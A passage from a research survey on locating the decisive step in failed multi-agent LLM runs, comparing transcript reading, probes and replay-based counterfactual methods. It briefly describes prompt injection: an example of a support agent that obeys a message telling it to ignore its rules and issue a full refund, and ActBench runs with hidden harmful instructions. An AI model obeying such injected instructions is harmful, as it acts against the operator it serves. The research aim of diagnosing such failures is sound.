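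|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asked Searcher for the Sunday price of an adult ticket |
| 2 | Searcher | Opened the price list and reported $18.50, which is the weekday price |
| 3 | Planner | Asked Coder for the cost of three tickets plus the booking fee |
| 4 | Coder | Wrote a program that crashed because of a missing bracket |
| 5 | Coder | Added the bracket and got $57.50 |
| 6 | Planner | Gave the user $57.50 as the answer |

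The failure began at step 2, when Searcher reported the wrong price. A reader can only see this by checking Searcher's report against the price list. The most conspicuous fault is the crash at step 4, which Coder fixed. The wrong total first appears in Coder's work at step 5, but Coder calculated correctly with the price it had.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. They write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. A mistake is decisive if correcting it turns the failure into a success, and the reader has to find the earliest one:

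decisive step = earliest t for which Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with the mistake at t corrected) = 0

The definition needs the word "earliest" because several corrections can each make the same run succeed. For example, Planner could have sent Searcher back at step 3 to check the day.

A run can also contain two lasting mistakes. If Coder had left out the booking fee as well, correcting only the price or only the fee would still give a wrong total. This is overdetermination again, so the but-for test would blame neither agent. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by also correcting the later steps, which leaves step 2 as the decisive step. This is a generous assumption, because the real agents might have made another mistake after the correction. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step by what happens when the system itself continues after the correction.

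### The Who&When transcripts

Zhang and colleagues also published Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed transcripts from 127 systems. A program assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single question. The other is Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by people, which supplied 58 transcripts. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that transcripts from the program-assembled systems have at most ten steps, while those from Magentic-One average 52 and run to as many as 130.

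Three experts divided up the transcripts of the failures, named an agent and a step for each, and marked the cases they were unsure about, which came to between 15% and 30% depending on the expert. They discussed those cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The process took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per transcript. They sometimes had to visit a website to decide whether an agent had overlooked a fact or the site didn't contain it. The labels are careful judgements, based on reading the logs, of what a correction would have changed.

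The researchers then gave the transcripts to GPT-4o in three ways:

- **Whole transcript:** the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

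The best scores at the time were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. These are averages over both kinds of transcript, with and without the correct answer to the user's question, and they come from different methods:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

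The methods were hardly better than guessing at finding the step, and the one that read the whole transcript at once was worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs the whole run to compare the agents but has trouble picking one detail out of a long text. Step-by-step reading keeps the text short, but the model must judge each step without seeing what it led to. All three methods got worse as transcripts got longer, and they almost never found the right step in transcripts of 93 to 130 steps.

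Combining the methods helped somewhat. When GPT-4o first named an agent from the whole transcript and then went through only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12.3% of the hand-made transcripts, up from 7.9% when it only read step by step.

### Newer models

Language models have improved a great deal at this since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several recent ones on part of Who&When:

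| Model | Agent, generated | Step, generated | Agent, hand-made | Step, hand-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

The exact percentages fit test sets of 63 generated and 28 hand-made transcripts. Opus 5's 82.14% is 23 of 28, its 35.71% is 10 of 28, and Terra's 52.38% is 33 of 63. These are too few transcripts to rank the models. Opus 4.8 identified the correct step in only one more hand-made transcript than Opus 5, and a 95% confidence interval for Opus 5's 35.71% runs from about 21% to 54%.

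The test may also have been easier than the full dataset. Zheng and colleagues report that the hand-made transcripts average 29 steps, well below 52, so some of the longest runs may be missing.

Even so, the progress since 2025 is clear. Zheng and colleagues report that large commercial models found the right step in 25% to 39% of the hand-made transcripts, while small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, found it in 0% to 11%. They write that the commercial models only modestly outperform the small ones, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

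### Why the agent is easier to name

Only one agent acts at each step in these systems, so a reader who finds the right step has also found the right agent. But an agent can act at several steps, so a reader who correctly blames Searcher for the aquarium failure but points to the wrong search still gets credit in the agent score.

Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 hand-made transcripts and the right step in 10. In the other 13 of those 23, it blamed the right agent for the wrong step. GPT-4o had a wider gap in a test by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, naming the right agent 60% of the time and the right step 7% of the time when given whole hand-made transcripts.

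There are also far fewer agents than steps. The hand-made transcripts average about six participants and 52 steps. One agent, the web browser, makes more of the decisive mistakes than any other, so a reader who knew nothing about a run could do fairly well on the agent score by always blaming the browser.

An answer that names both an agent and a step is right only as often as its step is right, so the step score better measures whether someone has solved both problems. But it can be too strict for a developer who only needs to know roughly where to look. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o's whole-transcript answers were within five steps of the annotated step in 43% of the hand-made transcripts.

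The agent score is useful for deciding which agent to improve first. Zhang and colleagues found that all three reading methods correctly identified the web browser as the agent that most often caused failures, even though the methods were often wrong about individual runs. As with credit for learning, errors in single runs matter less when someone only needs the total across runs.

### Looking inside the reader

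A model that gives the wrong step might still have computed something that points to the right one. Zheng and colleagues tested this on seven small open models. The researchers trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, on the activations, the numbers that each layer of a model produces for every token:

1. The model reads a transcript, and the researchers save its activations at the last token of each step.
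2. They label the annotated step 1 and every other step 0.
3. The probe learns a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for the annotated steps and low for the others.
4. On a new transcript, the probe scores every step and picks the highest.

The probe found the right step more often than the model's own answers for all seven models, on both kinds of transcript. Some of the results were:

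| Model and transcripts | Model's best answers | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, generated | 14% | 48% | 30% |
| Llama 3B, generated | 22% | 46% | 35% |
| Qwen 7B, hand-made | 7% | 29% | 11% |

Zheng and colleagues call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The results show that the activations contain information related to the failing step, and that a weighted sum is enough to extract it. But the probe was trained on labelled examples of failing steps, while the prompted model had none, so the probe might have found a pattern that the model never uses.

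The probe might also rely on a simpler cue than the mistake itself, such as the length of a step. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues trained a similar probe on a newer model with 9 billion parameters and compared it with a rule that always blames the longest step. On the hand-made transcripts, the probe was right 20.7% of the time and the rule 19.5%. On the generated ones, the probe was right 43.9% of the time and the rule 19.0%, so length can't explain the probe's success there. But a probe that used only a step's position or a few typical words could still appear to detect errors.

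*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports signs of such shortcuts in another dataset, AFTraj. AFTraj's test set has 108 failures caused by errors that researchers inserted and 55 caused by the agents' own errors. A linear probe found 78% of the inserted errors but only 31% of the agents' own. GPT-4.1, which read the transcripts, found 48% and 55%, respectively. The kind of task may explain part of the probe's uneven results, since all the coding failures had inserted errors. Among tasks in which agents use tools or act in an environment, the gap between the probe's two rates shrank from 47 points to 9 and was no longer statistically significant.

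Zheng and colleagues trained a probe at each of two places in every layer, which makes 56 probes for a model with 28 layers, and do not explain how they chose which one to report. If they picked the probe that scored best on the test transcripts, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

In their second experiment, grafting, the researchers try to use this information. They first find attention heads that tend to attend most to the failing step when the model is about to answer. These heads vote on a step in a new transcript, and a program then changes the activations of other heads so that the model is more likely to output that step's number. Grafting found the right step more often than the best prompt did, for all seven models and on both kinds of transcript. Gemma 4B's accuracy, for example, rose from 11% to 22% on generated transcripts and from 7% to 18% on hand-made ones.

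These gains show that the heads' vote is more accurate than the model's usual answer, but the model may not have already identified the mistake, because the researchers used labelled transcripts to select the heads and then used the result to change the output.

### Learning from failures without step labels

Developers can often detect a failed run automatically, but finding the decisive step takes an expert. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues therefore designed SOAP, a method that learns mainly from failed runs in which nobody has marked the decisive step.

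They also address downstream contamination, their term for later steps looking worse than the mistake that caused them. In one Who&When run, the task was to compare three carriers' prices for mailing a DVD to Colombia. The orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, told the web browser to look up DHL. The browser opened a FedEx tool instead and returned an empty form. The orchestrator recorded FedEx as done, and all the later work relied on that record.

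SOAP works in four steps:

1. An open model reads the failed runs, and a program averages its activations over each step.
2. The program finds the main directions in which these averages vary. Most steps are ordinary, so the directions mostly describe ordinary behaviour.
3. Each step of a new transcript gets a score S, which is high if the step fits a selected group of these directions poorly.
4. The program passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps that the model attended to while reading it.

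The final score of a step is:

new score = S + γ × weighted average of S over the later steps that draw on it

Suppose a faulty search scores 3, the crash it causes scores 4, and the step after the crash scores 1. If each step depends only on the one before it and γ is 0.6, the search's score becomes 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.4 and the crash's becomes 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, so the search now ranks first.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of the generated transcripts and 34.5% of the hand-made ones. Without passing scores back, those figures were 39.2% and 33.3%. The small gain on the hand-made transcripts is weak evidence for downstream contamination, which should matter more in long runs because they leave more room for late symptoms.

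SOAP also uses some step labels, taken from a fifth of the transcripts, to choose the directions, γ and other settings. The probe that did little better than the longest-step rule was trained on the same labels, so SOAP made better use of them. SOAP's ranking could serve as a shortlist, as the right step was among its top five in 51% of the hand-made transcripts.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, return to a measure of credit from reinforcement learning, the advantage. They compare how probable an action is under a trained language model and under the version from before that training:

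advantage = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

Here the constant β controls how far training can move the model. They prove that the equation holds if the training reached its optimum, which is hard to verify for a published model. They blame a failure on the step with the lowest value. On the hand-made transcripts, this came close to AgenTracer, a model trained specifically for failure attribution, which Jin and colleagues list at 20.7%. Computing the value requires no labels, but like any advantage, the value reflects what usually helps rather than what happened in this run.

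### Learning what a decisive step looks like

Jin and colleagues first checked whether decisive steps stand out in a model's activations. They used a silhouette index, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two groups form separate clusters. The best standard representation scored only 0.17 on the hand-made transcripts and 0.03 on the generated ones.

This is consistent with the probing results, because a probe can succeed if the groups differ along one direction out of thousands, while the silhouette index is computed across all of them together. The result suggests that whatever marks a decisive step is a small part of what the activations contain.

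Their method, ReCast, trains a second network to separate the decisive step from the rest. The network takes the whole sequence of steps as input. Each step is represented by activations from selected layers of a model with 27 billion parameters, along with a measure of how far the step departs from the average step in successful runs. Unlike SOAP, ReCast needs labelled failures, and the researchers collected 1,496 of them along with 1,044 successful runs.

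After training, the index rose to 0.59 and 0.29, and ReCast found the right step in 33.3% of the hand-made transcripts and 45.4% of the generated ones. It did much better when its training and test runs came from the same collection, reaching 84% on AFTraj and 91% on Who&When Pro, a larger dataset with inserted errors. These higher scores probably overstate how well it would do on a new system. Xu and Gao fine-tuned language models on one part of Who&When Pro and found that the models relied on where the agent's written reasoning stopped, which was also where the error had been inserted.

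### Rearranging the record

Some of the newest methods change only what the reader reads. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards. A program keeps all the steps of the agent that produced the result, then adds earlier steps by other agents if those steps hand over work or contain the same distinctive figures, names or quotations. In the aquarium run, the figure 18.50 could link Coder's program to Searcher's report. A language model then reads these steps, with a short overview of the whole run, and picks one of them.

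Luo and colleagues tested CoLFA on all 184 Who&When transcripts and gave the model the correct answer to each question. Using CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the right agent in 69.6% of transcripts and the right step in 46.2%. RAFFLES, an earlier method in which a model proposes a step and then repeatedly checks the proposal, found the right step in 44.0% with the same model. CoLFA was right about the step in only four more transcripts, but it needed a fifth as much text.

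*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports slightly higher scores with DuoTrace, a filter that narrows down the candidate steps before another method examines them. The best combination of filter and method identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%, which is consistent with 133 and 92 of 184 transcripts.

On the hand-made transcripts, quite different approaches now give similar results:

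| Method | Right step, generated | Right step, hand-made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step, with the correct answer (2025) | 26% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| SOAP | 48% | 34% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% |
| RAFFLES with Sonnet 5.5 | 48% | 36% |
| CoLFA with Sonnet 5.5 | 52% | 33% |

The test sets differ, and the gaps between the 2026 methods are only a few transcripts. Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels, since the annotators were often unsure at first.

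How the model reads a transcript still greatly affects whether it finds the right step. Sonnet 5.5 found the step in 3% of the hand-made transcripts when it read each one in one go, and in 33% when it used CoLFA. It named the right agent about as often with both methods.

Longer runs remain much harder. Luo and colleagues also used LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, this time without giving the model the correct answers. The best result identified the exact step in 23.6% of failures and came within five steps of it in 36.2%. They tested only two lighter models on LongRCA, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, so a stronger model might do better.

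## What does rerunning the events show that reading the record does not?

A reader of the aquarium transcript can see that Searcher reported the weekday price. To call that report the decisive step, the reader must also predict what the team would have done with the Sunday price. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers should rerun the events to find out instead of predicting the result. Researchers would restore the agents and their surroundings to a point partway through the run, change only the supposed cause, and let the agents continue.

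### The argument for an executed counterfactual

Researchers define the decisive step by what would have happened if it had been corrected, but they commonly identify it by having a person or a language model read the finished transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a judge who only reads can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. For example, the researchers who compiled MAST, a list of 14 ways agent teams fail, reported that agents often fail to verify results in successful runs too. If agents skip a check in most of their runs, most failed runs will contain a skipped check, whether or not it contributed to the failure.

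Counting such labels can mislead in another way. ActBench is a collection of runs with harmful instructions hidden in the material an agent works with. The instructions were in a response from a service in 84.9% of the runs where an agent did something unsafe, but they were also there in 84.6% of the tasks overall, so the first figure alone is not evidence that agents trust such responses too much. After adjusting for the type of attack and of risky behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp got an odds ratio of 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that the hiding place mattered.

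The researchers also had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model counted 22 papers that changed something in the middle of a run and let the agent continue, and the other counted 13. The first counted only one paper that restored a working state from the middle of a run, and the second counted three. These counts are only a rough guide because the models read short summaries of papers that the researchers happened to have collected.

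The argument works well against conclusions drawn from counts of labels. It is less convincing for simple cases, where a careful reader can predict the result. Coder's program multiplied the price by three and added the fee, so few people would need a rerun to know what it would do with $22.50. Pakhomov and Nijkamp leave room for this in their proposed standard, which has two parts:

- A claim that something in the history caused a failure needs reruns of that failure with the supposed cause changed. Otherwise, it needs a method that researchers have validated on failures whose causes they confirmed by rerunning.
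- The researchers must also report how closely a restored run matches the original when they change nothing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this a replay certificate.

They distinguish four ways of changing the history, which would look like this in the aquarium run:

| Change | Example | What a different outcome would show |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the error | Searcher's report gives $22.50 | The wrong price mattered |
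| Change the source | The same $18.50 seems to come from the user | It mattered who gave the price |
| Substitute neutral text of equal length | Harmless messages replace the earlier ones | The content mattered, and not just the length |
| Insert an error | In a successful run, Searcher's report gives $18.50 | The wrong price is enough to cause a failure |

In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, the same wrong claims appeared either as a model's own thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing the source raised the rate at which models openly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points. Someone reading a single transcript sees only one version, so they can't discover this effect.

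Editing the history isn't enough if the error also changed the world. If Searcher had already bought three weekday tickets, a corrected report would leave the team with a history that doesn't match its purchases. The researchers would then have to restart from before the purchase.

### How a replay works

To test whether Searcher's report caused the failure, a researcher would proceed as follows:

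1. Restore the state just before step 2, either from a saved copy or by repeating the recorded actions.
2. Keep Searcher's original report, let the team continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
3. Restore the same state, substitute the correct price, and let the team continue just as many times.
4. Compare the two success rates.

The unchanged reruns are necessary because language-model agents make partly random choices. Suppose the team succeeds in 2 of 20 unchanged reruns (10%), when Planner happens to check the price, and in 11 of 20 corrected reruns (55%). If the correction had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 6 times in 1,000.

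This is good evidence that correcting the report improves the team's chances from that point on. The size of the improvement is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 16 to 65 percentage points. The original run might still have failed with the corrected report, since 9 of the corrected reruns did. Showing that step 2 is the earliest decisive step would require the same comparison at step 1.

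A single successful rerun would be much weaker evidence. If a team recovers by chance 10% of the time, and a researcher tries one useless correction at each of 50 steps, the probability that at least one appears to work is more than 99%.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, found that chance has a large effect on whether a run succeeds. They took 54 successful runs by teams of web-browsing agents and reran each one three times with the same settings. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed. They also restarted 536 failed runs from the beginning, up to three times each and without guidance, and 6.9% of the 536 succeeded at least once.

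In one of those successes, the question was how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the agents couldn't get the weather data. In the rerun they didn't get the data either, but they correctly answered 30%, acknowledging that they had relied on general weather patterns.

Replay gives a more specific answer than the averages used in training, because all the reruns share this run's history up to the chosen step. Each rerun usually draws new random events after that step, so the result is a probability of success from that point. A strict counterfactual would also keep this run's later random events fixed.

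Replay also requires restoring everything that can affect what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 states in an environment where tools fail at random, with a fixed script in place of a language model. They restored five copies of each state, and those five always behaved like one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

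The saved copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 states matched the original. The final scores had matched even before this fix, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. Comparing only the final scores would therefore have missed the problem, though the test doesn't show whether the omission would matter for a real agent.

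### When changing a step changes everything after it

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents a tool for finding the responsible step by replay. Shah treats a run as a structural causal model, and a rule supplied by the user scores the outcome between 0 and 1. The tool can make five kinds of change at a step:

- Let the agent choose its action again.
- Force a particular action.
- Replace the result that came back from a tool.
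- Edit the history that the agent sees.
- Switch to a different language model from that step on.

The tool assigns blame by making the simplest change, which is to let the agent choose again. It keeps the earlier actions, reruns the rest several times, and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original outcome.

Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message containing the instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. Suppose the agent obeys such a message half the time, and always carries out a decision once it has made it:

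| Step | What the agent did | No refund when the agent chooses again from this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the order | 50% |
| 2 | Decided to give the refund | 50% |
| 3 | Issued the refund | 0% |
| 4 | Wrote a polite confirmation | 0% |

Looking up the order at step 1 had nothing to do with the refund, but rerunning from there makes it seem to matter as much as the decision at step 2. This is because the agent also makes that decision again, and half the time it decides differently.

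Shah solves this with the point-of-commitment rule, which assigns blame to the latest step where choosing again still has a statistically significant effect. Here that is step 2, because after it the agent is committed to the refund. The rule correctly assigns no blame to step 3, where the agent took the harmful action but no longer had a real choice.

The rule works less well if an agent has a small chance of noticing an error later. Suppose Planner rechecks the price at step 6 of the aquarium run 5% of the time. With enough reruns, this effect becomes statistically significant, and the rule assigns blame to step 6 for missing the chance to catch the error instead of to step 2 for the wrong price. With fewer reruns, it would probably assign blame to an earlier step, so the result depends partly on the number of reruns.

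The rule also names only one step, even if two steps had to go wrong together to cause the bad outcome. Shah estimates Shapley values for such cases. The tool keeps some steps as recorded, lets the agent choose again at the others, and measures how often the outcome is bad. It uses this rate as the value of each group of steps, and randomly samples the orders in which steps join a group.

Shah checked the method on artificial runs with known causes. In one, the outcome was bad only if the first two of three steps both went wrong. The correct total to divide was 0.91, which implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when chosen again, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The results for each step would then be:

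| Step | Effect of choosing again from this step | Correct Shapley value | Shah's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91 | 0.455 | 0.44 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.455 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | About 0 |

The single-step effects add up to 1.61, well above the total, and the point-of-commitment rule would attribute the outcome only to the second step. The Shapley estimates are close to the correct values. In another artificial run, only the middle step mattered, and the rule identified it correctly. These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are known and simple. Shah doesn't report a comparable test on real agents, whose runs are longer and whose true causes nobody knows.

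### Where a run's chances disappear

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, handle the problem of later changes differently. They estimate the probability of success after every step and look for the largest drop between one step and the next:

drop at a step = chance of success before the step − chance of success after it

In the refund example, the chance of a good outcome is 50% before and after the lookup and falls to 0% at the decision, so the lookup gets no blame. But when a failure requires two steps to go wrong together, the drop at each step depends on their order. In Shah's artificial run, the drops would be 0.21 and 0.70, while the Shapley value averages over both orders and splits the blame equally between the two steps.

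Shen and colleagues measured these drops in the chance of success in 47 failed attempts by a coding agent to fix real software bugs, using an average of 331 reruns per failure. They also had four OpenAI models read the transcripts and mark the first mistake. The measured chance of success didn't drop at 66% of the steps the models marked. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop.

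In one run, the success rate fell at step 6, when a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the program. Of the 32 reruns started before the search, 9 succeeded, and none of the 32 started after it did. Models that read the transcript tended to mark a later step, where the agent stated its mistaken diagnosis in full or acted on it.

This is strong evidence that reading and rerunning often point to different steps, but the exact figures are less certain. For most marked steps, the researchers used only 16 reruns before and 16 after, so they could easily have missed a drop of 10 percentage points. Large drops were clearly rare, since only 4 of the 95 different steps tested had a drop of 20 points or more. In simulations based on the measured curves, the method found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

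The two approaches also define responsibility differently. If Searcher always reported the weekday price, the team's chance of success would already be near zero before step 2, so the report would not lower it. Correcting the report could still make the run succeed. A mistake that the agent makes every time therefore gets little blame when blame is measured by the drop in the chance of success, as it does with the advantage. Shen and colleagues studied tasks that the agent solved in 2 to 6 of 8 attempts, which makes such cases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

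### Using replay to label failures

Researchers also use replay to produce training data. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 2,000 labelled failures from six agent systems in two ways. For a failed run, a language model reads the transcript and the correct solution, then proposes a small correction at the first step, and a program reruns the rest. If the run still fails, the model tries the second step, and so on until a correction leads to success. For a successful run, the program corrupts one action and keeps the altered run if it fails.

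The published procedure reruns each correction only once and stops at the first success, so it could label a harmless earlier step as the mistake if that step's rerun succeeds by luck. This risk grows with the number of steps before the real mistake.

*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses only the second approach, on a much larger scale. Its 12,326 failures come from 26 benchmarks. To create each failure, a program replays the beginning of a successful run and then inserts one error. The steps before the error stay identical, whereas they can change if a program generates the whole run again.

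Researchers who insert an error into a run know where the error is, but they can't be certain what effect it had. Over half of Luan and colleagues' reruns of successful runs failed without any inserted error. To show that an inserted error caused a failure, researchers would also have to continue the run from the same point without the error and check that it usually succeeds.

### Do inserted errors resemble natural ones?

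An inserted error happens at a definite step, but many natural failures have no such step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 natural failures of customer-service agents in simulated airline and retail tasks. They looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result, and found one in only 66 of the failures (11%).

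Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human when it could still have completed the task. By convention, an omission is labeled at the step where the agent gave up, usually near the end. In the datasets that Naagarajan and Streif tested, always blaming the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time. This rule did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step.

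Natural failures can also develop gradually. In 30 of the 47 failures that Shen and colleagues studied, no single step accounted for half of the lost chance of success. The steps with the largest drops rarely looked like obvious errors. The agent was only reading something in 81% of these steps and editing code in only 6%, whereas the models that read the transcripts put 31% of their labels on edits.

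Inserted errors are therefore useful for testing whether a method can find a known fault, but they poorly predict how well it will do on natural failures. This would also help explain why the probe in Xu and Gao's study found inserted errors much more often than the agents' own errors.

### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it fixes the run

Replay can also test a diagnosis without any label. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, give a language model the whole transcript of a failed run and ask for one step and one replacement action. They then restore the run to that step and continue it with the replacement:

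score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The subtraction removes successes that would have happened anyway. Even repeating the original action at a randomly chosen step led to success in 27.7% of reruns.

The test used 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop, with five reruns for each action. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on average, and the lowest-scoring, Claude Haiku 5.5, by 32.3 points. Models can therefore often find a correction that works, although 5 of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

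In one 44-step run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed these corrections:

| Correction | Models | Successes with the correction | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
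| Step 34: look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last correction was plausible enough for a strong model to propose, but it made things worse. Five reruns are too few to judge some of the other corrections, because a gap as large as 3 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur by chance about one time in six. The averages over all 62 failures are therefore much more reliable than any single result.

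Canale and Soulis stress that an effective correction doesn't necessarily identify the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step could fix the run and so pass the test. Either correction is enough for an operator who wants to fix the run, but an engineer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know about step 5.

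### Limits of replay and replies to them

The most obvious limit is the number of reruns. Measuring every drop in a long run takes 331 reruns per failure, which few developers could manage. Shen and colleagues could halve that number by leaving out the final confirmation, but the simulated method then found the exact step only 16% of the time. Testing a model's suggestion first hardly helped, because the suggested step rarely had a large drop. Testing whether one proposed correction works takes far fewer reruns, ten in *ReplayRCA*.

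Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, restore the agent's history at one decision, change only what the model sees, and compare several samples of its next action. This takes little compute because the rest of the task isn't rerun. It could show that Planner asks for a second look at the price when the transcript mentions Sunday more clearly, but not whether the second look leads to the right total.

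Some environments can't be restored at all. When Luan and colleagues replayed one run, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered the first time, because it had received too many. Their tool supplies recorded responses before the chosen step, but after that the agent uses the live web. Shen and colleagues discarded runs whose commands gave different results the second time, which left 70 of 94. Shah used simulated tools, as did Canale and Soulis. Researchers therefore know most about failures in the settings that are easiest to restore, and less about agents that send real emails or spend real money.

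A correction can also supply the answer instead of removing the error. At step 1 of the aquarium run, a helper that knows the solution could have Planner ask Searcher to confirm that the Sunday price is $22.50. The run would probably succeed, and a search for the earliest successful correction would identify step 1 as the error, even though no agent made a mistake there. AgenTracer is vulnerable to this problem because its helper sees the correct solution, although the helper is told to make a minimal change and not reveal the whole answer.

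Shah avoids the problem by letting the agent choose again, which adds no new information to the run. But an agent that always makes the same mistake will make it again. Canale and Soulis don't show their models the correct result, and they remove explanatory text from the replacement actions so that a model can't pass on a plan. Replacements that only made the agent read something raised the success rate by 41.1 points, compared with 46.5 points for replacements that redid the faulty action. This suggests that corrections can work without doing the task for the agent, although the failures in the two groups differed.

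A failure may have several fixes that would each be enough, or it may have no single-step fix. In the aquarium run, correcting step 2, 3 or 6 could lead to success. The usual definition picks the earliest fix, Shah's rule tends to pick the latest, and *ReplayRCA* accepts any of them. If Coder also forgets the booking fee, only a replay that corrects both mistakes will show that they caused the failure together.
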